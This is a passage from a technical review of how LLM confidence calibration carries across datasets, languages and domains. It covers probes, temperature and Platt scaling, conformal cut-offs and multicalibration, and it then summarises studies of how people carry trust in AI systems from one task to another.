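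| Qwen2.5-3B | Added word | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

The new method transferred better in five of the six tests on unseen datasets. For Gemma and Llama, a developer who chose by TriviaQA score would have picked the ordinary probe, which did worse on the other datasets. The two kinds of probe read activations at different tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

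Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models have a transferable signal of correctness. Their evidence supports this only for factual recall, since all three datasets consist of short factual questions. It doesn't show that a probe trained on trivia would work on arithmetic or law. Azizian and colleagues had also found transfer between datasets of short factual questions.

The results also don't support the idea of a single direction. When the researchers reduced Gemma's activations to their 16 main directions, the probe kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and HaluEval but lost all of it on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

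### From one language to another

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on a model's French answers and tested it on answers to the same questions in five other languages. The questions came from two datasets. MKQA contains general-knowledge questions, and the other contains exam questions that the model had to answer without seeing the answer options. The results here are for Qwen3 8B.

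| Language | MKQA: accuracy | MKQA: AUROC | MKQA: ECE | Exam: accuracy | Exam: AUROC | Exam: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (training) | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.24 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

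The probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in every language. Kyriakou and colleagues also trained probes on each of the other languages. Across all pairs of training and test languages, discrimination generally declined as the languages became less alike. Calibration transferred best between languages in which the model's accuracy was similar, which is what label shift would produce.

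Similar accuracy does not guarantee similar calibration, though. The model was equally accurate in Russian and Japanese on the exam questions, but the probe's calibration error was 0.42 in one and 0.31 in the other. On MKQA, the model was as accurate in Spanish as in French, but the error still rose from 0.12 to 0.20 in Spanish.

The probe's percentages were much closer to the truth than the model's stated confidence, which had an error of 0.59 on the Spanish MKQA questions. But the stated confidence was easy to improve on, because the model got most answers wrong. Giving every MKQA answer zero confidence would have produced an average error of only 0.17 across the six languages.

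### From one subject to another

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* measured how changing the subject affects a probe's calibration. The first of its two main probes estimates whether a finished answer is right. The second learns to predict the first one's confidence from the activations before the model starts to answer, so the model doesn't have to generate the answer first. For comparison, the study trained a third probe directly on the activations before the answer.

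With 500 training examples, averaged over five models, the calibration errors were as follows.

| Tested on | Probe trained directly | Probe trained on the first probe's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The training dataset | 0.225 | 0.186 |
| Another dataset in the same domain | 0.306 | 0.273 |
| Another domain | 0.601 | 0.561 |

The domains were factual recall, logic and mathematics. Within a domain, the two-probe method kept most of its advantage on a new dataset. Across domains, the advantage was inconsistent. With 400 examples instead of 500, the two-probe method had the higher error, 0.621 against 0.582.

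An error near 0.6 is worse than an uninformed guess would produce. The study selected questions so that 35% to 65% of the answers were right, so giving every answer 50% confidence would have had an error of at most 0.15. Because the base rates were so similar, label shift can't explain most of the failure. A more likely cause is the clustering by task that Azizian and colleagues found, since a probe can give nearly every answer from an unfamiliar cluster an extreme score.

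A direct probe trained on only 25 labelled answers from the target dataset had an average error of 0.303. That was about the same as the error of a probe trained on 500 answers from another dataset in the same domain, and half the error of one trained on 500 answers from a different domain.

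## Whether a correction or cut-off fitted in one domain works in another

A developer can also correct the model's confidence without changing the model. The developer checks a sample of answers in the source domain, measures how far the confidence is off, and adjusts all later confidence by the same rule. The developer can instead use the checked answers to set a confidence cut-off below which the system withholds its answer. Both methods take little effort, but each relies on something staying the same in the target domain.

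### Correcting the percentage

Temperature scaling works on the raw score *z_k* that the model gives to each option *k*:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer picks the *T* that gives the highest overall probability to the correct options in the source domain. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

Platt scaling needs only a single confidence *c* for each answer, so it also works on stated confidence:

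$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\ell+b)}},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *ℓ* is the log-odds of the raw confidence, *w* stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and *b* shifts them up or down. Logistic regression on the checked answers gives both values. With two options, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with *w* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0, so confidence above 50% stays above 50%, even if most answers with that confidence are wrong.

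For example, suppose answers given at 90% confidence in the source domain are right 70% of the time. A temperature of 2.59 maps 90% to 70%, and so does Platt scaling with *w* = 1 and *b* = −1.35. But the temperature maps 60% to 54%, while Platt scaling maps it to 28%. If nearly all the checked answers had confidence around 90%, the data can't show which correction is right for answers at 60%, and the target domain may contain many of those.

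Using a correction or cut-off from one domain in another relies on answers with the same raw confidence being right equally often in both. If a correction lowers a confidence of 90% to 70%, but answers given with 90% confidence in the new domain are right 92% of the time, the correction increases the error from 2 points to 22.

A correction that lowers 90% confidence to 70% helps in a new domain if the model's accuracy where it reports 90% confidence is below the midpoint, 80%, and does harm if it is above. If the accuracy is 85%, for example, the model is 5 points overconfident before the correction and 15 points underconfident after it. A correction can therefore do harm even when the model is overconfident in both domains. It helps only if the overconfidence in the new domain is more than half the size of the correction. The size of the correction needed can vary a lot, as the best temperatures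 did across Imam's 11 datasets.

### Domains with the same direction of bias

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, applied Platt scaling to the wording of answers. Their system corrects a confidence signal, looks up hedges such as "probably" that match the corrected value, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. Three other language models, standing in for human readers, then judge how confident the new wording sounds.

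They fitted a correction on each of three datasets, the MMLU exam, SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA, and tested each correction on all three without refitting. The table shows how much the calibration error of the wording fell, averaged over five open models, when the signal was agreement among 20 sampled answers.

| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
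|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every pair improved on average, as it did with the two other signals Yeh and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the models being biased in the same direction on all three datasets. Measured by the agreement signal, the models were overconfident by about 18 points on MMLU and 33 points on each of the other two. A correction sized for MMLU is too small for TruthfulQA, but it still moves confidence in the right direction.

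The 62% for the TruthfulQA correction on MMLU is harder to explain. A 33-point correction should barely help where the overconfidence is 18 points, yet this one did better than MMLU's own. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a weak bias gives the in-domain correction too little to learn from. However, their published percentages and absolute changes imply an uncorrected error of about 0.33 in this test and 0.21 in the in-domain one. The two tests apparently didn't start from the same MMLU answers, so comparing them is unreliable. The study also includes no domain where the models were underconfident, as Michael and colleagues' models were on SAT reading questions. A correction for overconfidence would have increased the error in such a domain.

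Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested transfer between GSM8K and GSMHard, a harder set of the same kind of word problems. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. Besides temperature scaling, they tried isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never gives a higher raw confidence a lower corrected one. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

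| Model | Fitted on | Used on | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Isotonic regression fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.539 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.304 | 0.019 |

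Corrections from the easier set helped on the harder one in all four cases, though they left most of the error in place. Corrections from the harder set did harm in three of four. The difference in the size of the bias explains this. Llama's average confidence was close to 100% on both sets, while its accuracy was 82% on GSM8K and 35% on GSMHard. The correction needed is therefore a reduction of about 17 points on GSM8K and about 62 on GSMHard. Applying the smaller reduction to GSMHard helps a little, but applying the larger one to GSM8K leaves the model badly underconfident.

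The exception was temperature scaling for Qwen. The best temperatures for the two sets were similar, at 3.90 and 4.48, and Qwen's raw probabilities were probably so close to 1 that most stayed high at either temperature.

A correction can fail more badly when the model changes than when the questions do. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's GSM8K temperature to Llama's answers on the same problems, Llama's error rose from 0.166 to 0.824. Llama got 82.4% of those problems right, so its corrected confidence must have been near zero on almost every answer. A developer who replaces the model behind a product therefore has to refit the correction, even if the users' questions stay the same. In most of Ma and colleagues' tests, refitting on just 50 checked answers brought a large improvement.

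### Cut-offs that limit the error rate

Some users don't need an accurate percentage, only a cut-off above which few answers are wrong. Conformal risk control chooses one from a set of checked answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use a version that aims to keep the error rate among the answers given below a limit *α*, with a probability *δ* of failing. They set *α* to 10% and *δ* to 5%. In terms of confidence, the cut-off is

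$$\tau^*=\min\{\tau: U(k_\tau,n_\tau)\le\alpha\},\qquad U(k,n)=F^{-1}_{\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k)}(1-\delta)$$

where *n_τ* is the number of checked answers with confidence of at least *τ*, and *k_τ* is the number of those that are wrong. The function *F*⁻¹ gives a quantile of the Beta distribution. The bound *U* is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors among *n* answers would have a probability of only 5%.

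The method allows at most four errors among 100 answers above a candidate cut-off. If the true error rate were 10%, four or fewer errors would occur only 2.4% of the time, but five or fewer would occur 5.8% of the time. Even with no errors, the method requires at least 29 answers.

The method works even if the confidence is uncalibrated, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the checked answers and the later ones behave like random draws from the same pool. A new domain breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies.

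Salem and colleagues fitted a cut-off on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question, and used it on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With this cut-off, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none of the ARC questions, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8%, compared with 69.5% when the cut-off was fitted on ARC. The table shows what share of the ARC questions Llama answered once some checked ARC answers were available.

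| Checked ARC answers | Cut-off from ARC answers only | Cut-off from MMLU-Pro and ARC answers together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 25 checked answers, the method can't set a cut-off because it needs at least 29. With 100, the old MMLU-Pro data no longer helped, and dropping it raised the share of questions answered by 20 percentage points.

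In Salem and colleagues' other test, which applied a cut-off from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, the models answered nothing. They conclude that the two datasets are too different for a cut-off to carry over. But the models also answered nothing when the cut-off came from 500 checked TriviaQA answers, so the transfer wasn't the problem. More likely, even the most confident TriviaQA answers were wrong too often, or confidence separated right answers from wrong ones too poorly.

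A cut-off fitted on a hard domain made the system too cautious on an easy one, which is safe but means it answers fewer questions. Using a cut-off from an easy domain on a hard one is dangerous. For Qwen3-4B, a cut-off fitted on easy ARC questions led to a 23.3% error rate on hard ones, with difficulty defined by a separate model's confidence. Changing the prompt had a similar effect. The cut-off for the standard prompt led to a 20.3% error rate when a new prompt asked the model to reason step by step. Refitting the cut-off reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

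A change in the mix of questions could also push the error rate above the limit. Salem and colleagues fitted cut-offs on equal shares of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested them on a set in which half the questions were hard. Over 500 random splits, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, or 31% when another model defined the difficulty levels.

Even with no shift, the method exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials instead of the promised 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of checked answers. Another likely reason is that the procedure tries 100 cut-offs and keeps the most permissive one that passes, so it can select one that passed by chance.

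Their own method sets a separate cut-off for each group of questions. With no shift, it eliminated the violations on ARC for Qwen and Llama, but Qwen answered only 48% of the questions instead of 85%. When they tightened a single cut-off until the model answered equally few questions, that cut-off protected the worst-off group about as well, even with the changed mix. Most of the added safety therefore came from answering fewer questions, although finding that single cut-off required knowing how many questions the model would answer under the group method.

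### Correcting many groups at once

Platt scaling applies one curve to all answers, so it can't fix a model that is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another at the same confidence. Multicalibration corrects confidence within each of many groups, which may overlap. Its input is a list of groups and a set of checked answers, each marked with the groups it belongs to. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure a group's error as

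$$K(g)=\sum_v P(c=v\mid g)\,\bigl(v-P(\text{correct}\mid c=v,\,g)\bigr)^2$$

This is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level *v* within group *g*. The usual algorithm reduces it by patching:

1. For every group and confidence level, compare the confidence *v* with the actual accuracy *u* of those answers.
2. Give each combination a value, which is its share of all answers times (*v* − *u*)².
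3. Take the combination with the highest value and replace its confidence *v* with *u*.
4. Repeat until every group's error is within a tolerance.

Each patch lowers the Brier score by exactly the patch's value. Because the groups overlap, a patch for one group can create an error in another, which a later patch has to repair.

The next table follows the algorithm through 1,000 answers that all start at 80% confidence. The listed groups are medical questions and questions that require a calculation.

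| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Start | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, with calculation | 200 | 50% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Medical, no calculation | 300 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Other, with calculation | 100 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Other, no calculation | 400 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At the start, medical answers are right 68% of the time, so their patch has a value of 0.5 × 0.12² = 0.0072. Answers with a calculation are right 60% of the time, so their patch has a value of 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012. The calculation patch has the higher value, so it is applied first, and the confidence in those 300 answers becomes 60%.

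That patch lowers confidence too little for the medical calculations and should not have lowered it for the other 100. The other 100 can't be corrected yet, because 60% is now exactly right for the calculation group as a whole. The second patch lowers the medical calculations to 50%. The other 100 are then the only calculations at 60%, so the third patch returns them to 80%. Both groups are now calibrated at every confidence level, and the Brier score has fallen from 0.160 to 0.142.

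The 400 remaining answers belong to neither group, so they are still 15 points underconfident. Small groups also get weaker protection, because the tolerance on *K*(*g*) is a constant divided by the group's share of the data. It is 50 times as large for a group with 1% of the answers as for one with 50%.

### Changed mixes and unlisted groups

Multicalibration assumes that accuracy stays the same within each listed group at each confidence level. Whether this protects against a changed mix of questions depends on the condition from Kim and colleagues (2022), under which the source errors, reweighted to the target's mix, must average zero at every level *v*:

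$$E_S\bigl[\omega\,(y-v)\mid c=v\bigr]=0$$

where *ω* is an answer's weight and *y* is its outcome, 1 or 0. Now let the change of mix depend only on the listed groups, so that *ω* is a sum of a fixed amount *a_g* for each group *g* that a question belongs to. The left-hand side becomes

$$\sum_g a_g\,P_S(g\mid c=v)\,\bigl(P_S(\text{correct}\mid c=v,\,g)-v\bigr)$$

Multicalibration makes the last bracket zero for every group, so the sum is zero whatever the amounts are. The developer doesn't have to know the target's mix in advance. In the example, a clinic that asks only medical questions would get calibrated confidence without refitting.

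The argument fails if the mix changes inside a group. For example, half of the 300 medical questions without a calculation might concern adults and half infants, with accuracies of 95% and 65%. At 80% confidence the errors cancel, so the algorithm finds nothing to patch, but at a children's hospital the confidence would be 15 points too high. The condition doesn't cover this case because no combination of the listed groups can give infants more weight than adults. It also doesn't cover a question whose right answer changes, or a kind of question that the source lacks.

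One remedy is to list more groups, but each needs enough checked answers, and extra groups can do harm. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common questions that the model gets right 100%, 0% and 60% of the time. With one group, containing the first two questions, the algorithm corrects both exactly. If a second group containing all three is added, the highest-value patch sets the confidence for every question to 80%. The remaining errors then largely cancel, and the algorithm stops.

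### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues looked for useful groups in Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on four benchmarks, using P(True) as the initial confidence. They formed topic groups by clustering questions with similar content. To form reasoning groups, they had another model answer ten yes/no questions about each chain of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or treated several answers as plausible.

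The topic correction seemed to work on computer-security questions, where answers with 70–80% confidence averaged 76.1% confidence and 74.7% accuracy. But among those answers, only 50.0% were right when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Judging from the percentages, these groups contained 34 and 53 answers respectively, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of 40 points is too large to be chance.

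Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on held-out questions by 11.3% on MMLU, 15.0% on MMLU-Pro, 12.4% on TriviaQA and 4.5% on PopQA. Reasoning groups alone also calibrated confidence within topics better than a single correction for all answers did, which suggests that the same sign of doubt means much the same thing in different subjects.

If so, corrections based on reasoning should also carry over better. Fedorova and colleagues tested this by applying the corrections fitted on each of the four benchmarks to the other three without refitting, which gives twelve transfers. The table gives Brier scores. A "single correction" is one that ignores groups.

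| Fitted on | Tested on | No correction | Single correction | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
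| PopQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |

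The single correction was worse than no correction in five directions, all to or from PopQA. Qwen3-8B got only 21% of PopQA right, compared with 62% to 83% of the other datasets, so a correction fitted on PopQA pushes confidence far too low elsewhere. Between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where accuracy was 83% and 75%, the single correction worked almost as well as one fitted on the target. Likewise, Kyriakou and colleagues found that the calibration of probes carried over best between languages with similar accuracy.

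Topic groups helped much less in a new domain than reasoning groups. A target question may not fit any of the source domain's topics, but a reasoning group such as "treats several answers as plausible" applies in both domains. Using both kinds of groups scored best in-domain on all four benchmarks, but reasoning groups alone did better in eleven of the twelve transfers. A developer who chose by in-domain score would have picked the combination, which was second-best in nearly every transfer.

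The uncorrected confidence was easy to improve on because P(True) was so poorly calibrated. Giving every MMLU answer 83% confidence, the model's average accuracy there, would have scored 0.139, far better than the raw 0.233. Using the average accuracy on each of the other datasets in the same way would have scored 0.186 on MMLU-Pro, 0.236 on TriviaQA and 0.166 on PopQA. Corrections from reasoning groups beat this baseline in eight of the twelve directions. The four failures were the transfers between PopQA and the two exams, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, in both directions. In those cases, a user who knew only the model's average accuracy in the new domain would have done better to give every answer that confidence than to use the corrected confidence.

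## How people carry trust from one task to the next

Most chatbot users judge the system by how it did on earlier tasks, as the lawyer Crabill did with ChatGPT, because they have no probe, cut-off or fitted correction to go by. Researchers have studied this habit by having each participant use one system for several tasks.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

In an early experiment with robots, reported in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) showed 32 people a household robot that picked up objects or moved around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that parked or drove through junctions. For each machine, participants first sorted twelve tasks by type and difficulty. They rated their trust in the machine's ability to do three of the tasks on a seven-point scale, watched it succeed or fail at two tasks, and then rated the three again.

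Trust changed most for tasks of the type people had watched, but it also changed for the other type. For example, seeing the household robot pick up a bottle affected trust in its ability to cross a room, but less than trust in its ability to pick up a can. Afterward, trust in the household robot for a task of the same type differed from trust in it for the watched task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type.

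Trust gained from a success carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, the difference in trust was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. This pattern is reasonable if a machine that can do a hard task can also do an easy one, which isn't always true of AI. Failures seemed to lower trust more in harder tasks than in easier ones, but the evidence was weak. One participant who had seen the robot fail to get around a stationary item wrote, "I don't think it can follow a moving object".

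Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the robot as a whole. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in the robot to do tasks like the ones they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of the other type. A general question about trust is therefore a poor guide to whether people will trust a system with a new type of task. The experiment was small, and participants had nothing at stake because they only gave ratings and did not have to rely on the robot.

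### One assistant with three levels of accuracy

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested tasks closer to those of a chatbot. 240 American adults worked with one simulated AI assistant on checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

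On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. They also gave a starting estimate before each new task.

These starting estimates depended on the previous task. In the main analysis, which allows each person to have their own baseline, people whose belief in the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. In a simpler analysis, they started 4.3 points higher.

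Some of this link may come from personality, since people who trust technology in general will give high estimates in every task even if nothing carries over. Starting estimates rose by 8.4 points for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Biswas and colleagues checked that the carry-over didn't depend on AI literacy or on how much people enjoy thinking, but they didn't check general trust. Personality can't explain all of it, though. When the researchers left beliefs out of the analysis, the assistant's accuracy on the previous task predicted the next starting estimate, and the first task had been chosen at random.

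Within each task, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but slowly. To work out how fast they should have moved, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 80% and replies "82%" and "73%" is treating the 80% as if it came from ten observations, eight of them right. Bayes' rule then gives the step after trial *t*:

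$$\Delta_t=\frac{f_t-m_{t-1}}{n_0+t}$$

Here *f_t* is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the Bayesian estimate before the trial, and *n₀* is the weight of the starting belief, which is ten in this example. Participants' actual steps averaged 52% of the Bayesian ones, so they changed their minds about half as much as they should have, given their own replies. Many replies to the hypothetical questions were unusable, so this average comes from only 3,430 trials. With looser rules for including replies, it was 47% to 49%.

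Suppose a person starts a task believing that the assistant is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as strongly as if they had already seen it get eight out of ten answers right. Its true accuracy on the task is 30%, and it gets three of the next ten right. A Bayesian would now count 8 + 3 = 11 right answers out of 20 and estimate its accuracy at 55%. A person who makes only half of that change would estimate 67.5%.

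If this person can do the task correctly 60% of the time, they should stop handing it over once they believe that doing so succeeds less than 60% of the time. The Bayesian would stop after seven trials on average. The person who updates more slowly would still be handing it over after ten, and the task would be done correctly half as often as if they did it themselves.

Slow learning also makes carry-over last longer. Suppose one person finishes the previous task at 85% and another at 45%. If 30% of that gap carries over, they start the next task 12 points apart. After both see the same ten trials, two Bayesians would be 6 points apart, while two people learning at half that rate would still be 9 points apart.

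People's odds of letting the assistant answer rose by about 21% with each 10-point increase in their belief in it and fell by about 14% with each 10-point increase in confidence in their own ability.

### How much carry-over is rational

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would reset completely at the start of a new task, so they treat any carry-over of trust as a bias. Their earlier paper, *Mind the Gap!* (2025), calls this principle choice independence and describes it as an axiom of expected utility theory. But that theory's independence axiom is about preferences between gambles, and it doesn't rule out learning about one uncertain quantity from another correlated with it. All three tasks in the experiment used the same assistant, and an assistant that is good at one task may well be good at others.

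A simple model shows how much should carry over. Write a system's accuracy in domain *d* as

$$a_d=m_d+g+s_d$$

where *m_d* is the average accuracy of comparable systems in that domain, *g* is how much better or worse this system is in general, and *s_d* is how much better or worse it is in that domain alone. If *g* and *s_d* are independent and normally distributed, and *s_d* varies equally in every domain, the correlation between accuracy in two domains is

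$$\rho=\frac{Var(g)}{Var(g)+Var(s)}$$

A user who has tried the system in domain A should then expect its accuracy in domain B to be

$$E[a_B]=m_B+\rho\,(E[a_A]-m_A)$$

A 10-point higher belief in domain A should therefore raise the starting belief in domain B by 10*ρ* points. The table shows the right starting belief when comparable systems average 60% in both domains.

| Belief after the first task | No correlation | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.8 |
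|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 51% | 36% |

Fully resetting trust for a new task is right only if the correlation between tasks is zero. Biswas and colleagues found a carry-over of 3 to 4 points, which would be right if the correlation were 0.3 to 0.4.

In the experiment, carrying trust over was a mistake because each accuracy level appeared only once. After the task with 90% accuracy, the next one averaged 45%, and after the task with 30% accuracy, it averaged 75%. Someone who knew the design should have lowered their starting belief by 5 points for every additional 10 points of accuracy in the previous task. Participants didn't know the design, so the experiment can't show that their carry-over was irrational.

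The right amount of trust to carry over can also differ between pairs of tasks. Soh and colleagues built a Bayesian model in which a success or failure on one task changes trust in another according to how similar the two are. The model also includes a prior belief about each task's difficulty, so it can reproduce the finding that trust moves more easily from hard tasks to easy ones. It predicted people's trust in unseen tasks better than earlier models that reduce trust in a robot to one number. A person can therefore carry over some trust between dissimilar tasks and still reason much as a Bayesian would.

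### How strongly accuracy correlates across tasks

Language models that score well on one kind of test usually score well on others. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard in July 2026 for 96 configurations of recent models, where a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. The twelve benchmarks ranged from academic questions to coding and professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), quotes average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies.

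*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Its data and Zhu's both come from the company Artificial Analysis, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Much of the correlation exists because newer models are better at almost everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the benchmarks' main shared factor. If that were the only factor they shared, a rough calculation suggests that removing half of its variance would lower the average correlation from 0.79 to about 0.65. A user who already knows that a model is new should therefore carry over somewhat less trust from its first good answers to other tasks.

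In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found an average correlation of 0.82 across eight benchmarks in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the newest models, the average across four benchmarks was 0.43. That figure comes from just four models, and some of the benchmarks had become too easy to separate strong models, which tends to weaken correlations. The correlation between tests of code writing and hard general knowledge was 0.04. Zhu's larger and more recent sample gives little reason to think the general pattern has disappeared, but particular pairs of tasks may still be nearly unrelated.

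Most of these correlations are higher than the 0.3 to 0.4 that would justify the carry-over in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. If real assistants behave like the models on these leaderboards, participants may have carried over too little trust. However, the comparison is loose. Zhu's main analysis left out the one benchmark with images, so it doesn't cover tasks like the picture questions. Averages over a whole benchmark may also correlate more strongly than accuracy on the narrow tasks one person does in an afternoon.

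Even with a correlation of 0.8, a model that is better than others at trivia is probably better than others at legal citations, but it may still get far fewer citations right than trivia questions. Suppose comparable models average 90% on trivia and 50% on citations. By the formula above, a model with 95% on trivia should get about 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 54% on citations. A user who assumes that citations are as easy for models as trivia will expect 94%. Crabill may have made this kind of mistake. It would have been reasonable to think that ChatGPT was a good system, but he also needed to know how good such systems were at producing citations.

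The correlations also concern accuracy, not how well a model's confidence indicates which of its answers are wrong. In Cacioli's exam study, that ability appeared to be only weakly correlated across subjects. A user therefore has more reason to carry over a belief about how often a model is right than a habit of accepting its confident answers.

### When distrust carries over

Errors in one task can also make people distrust a system in another. *Mind the Gap!* (Erlei et al., 2024) describes an experiment with two prediction tasks. When the AI made a systematic error in one, people trusted it less in the other too and handed over fewer of those decisions to it.

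In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study the effect of confident errors. Participants saw a simulated system's answer to a question along with its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They then learned whether the system was right. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could look up the answers. Normally the system was right 70% of the time and gave higher confidence to its right answers.

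In the main experiment, some participants saw 60 normal questions. Others saw ten normal questions, then five that the system got wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 normal ones. After the confident errors, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw only normal questions. Their judgements of whether the system was right were also less accurate, at 78% compared with 89%. Five right answers given with low confidence lowered bets less.

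The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows averages for the last 20 of the 60 questions, except for winnings, which cover questions 19 to 60.

| Confident errors | Average bet | Correct judgements | Winnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
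| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

People who had seen five confident errors were still betting less at least 25 questions later, even though they had largely relearned how to read the system's confidence and judged its answers nearly as well as the group that had seen none. Bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the system because people bet on their own judgement, so someone who was sure that an answer was wrong could also bet 10 cents.

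In another version, the system answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors on only one type. Participants' bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. More than half of the drop carried over, although participants saw a label showing each question's type.

Lower bets cost participants money because the system returned to normal after the errors. But nobody had told them it would, and a few confident errors are evidence that a system's confidence may be unreliable elsewhere. The more strongly failures of confidence are correlated across domains, the further bets on the other type should have fallen. Whether or not the response was rational, poor calibration in one domain can make people rely less on a system in another domain where its confidence is sound.

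### From one system to others

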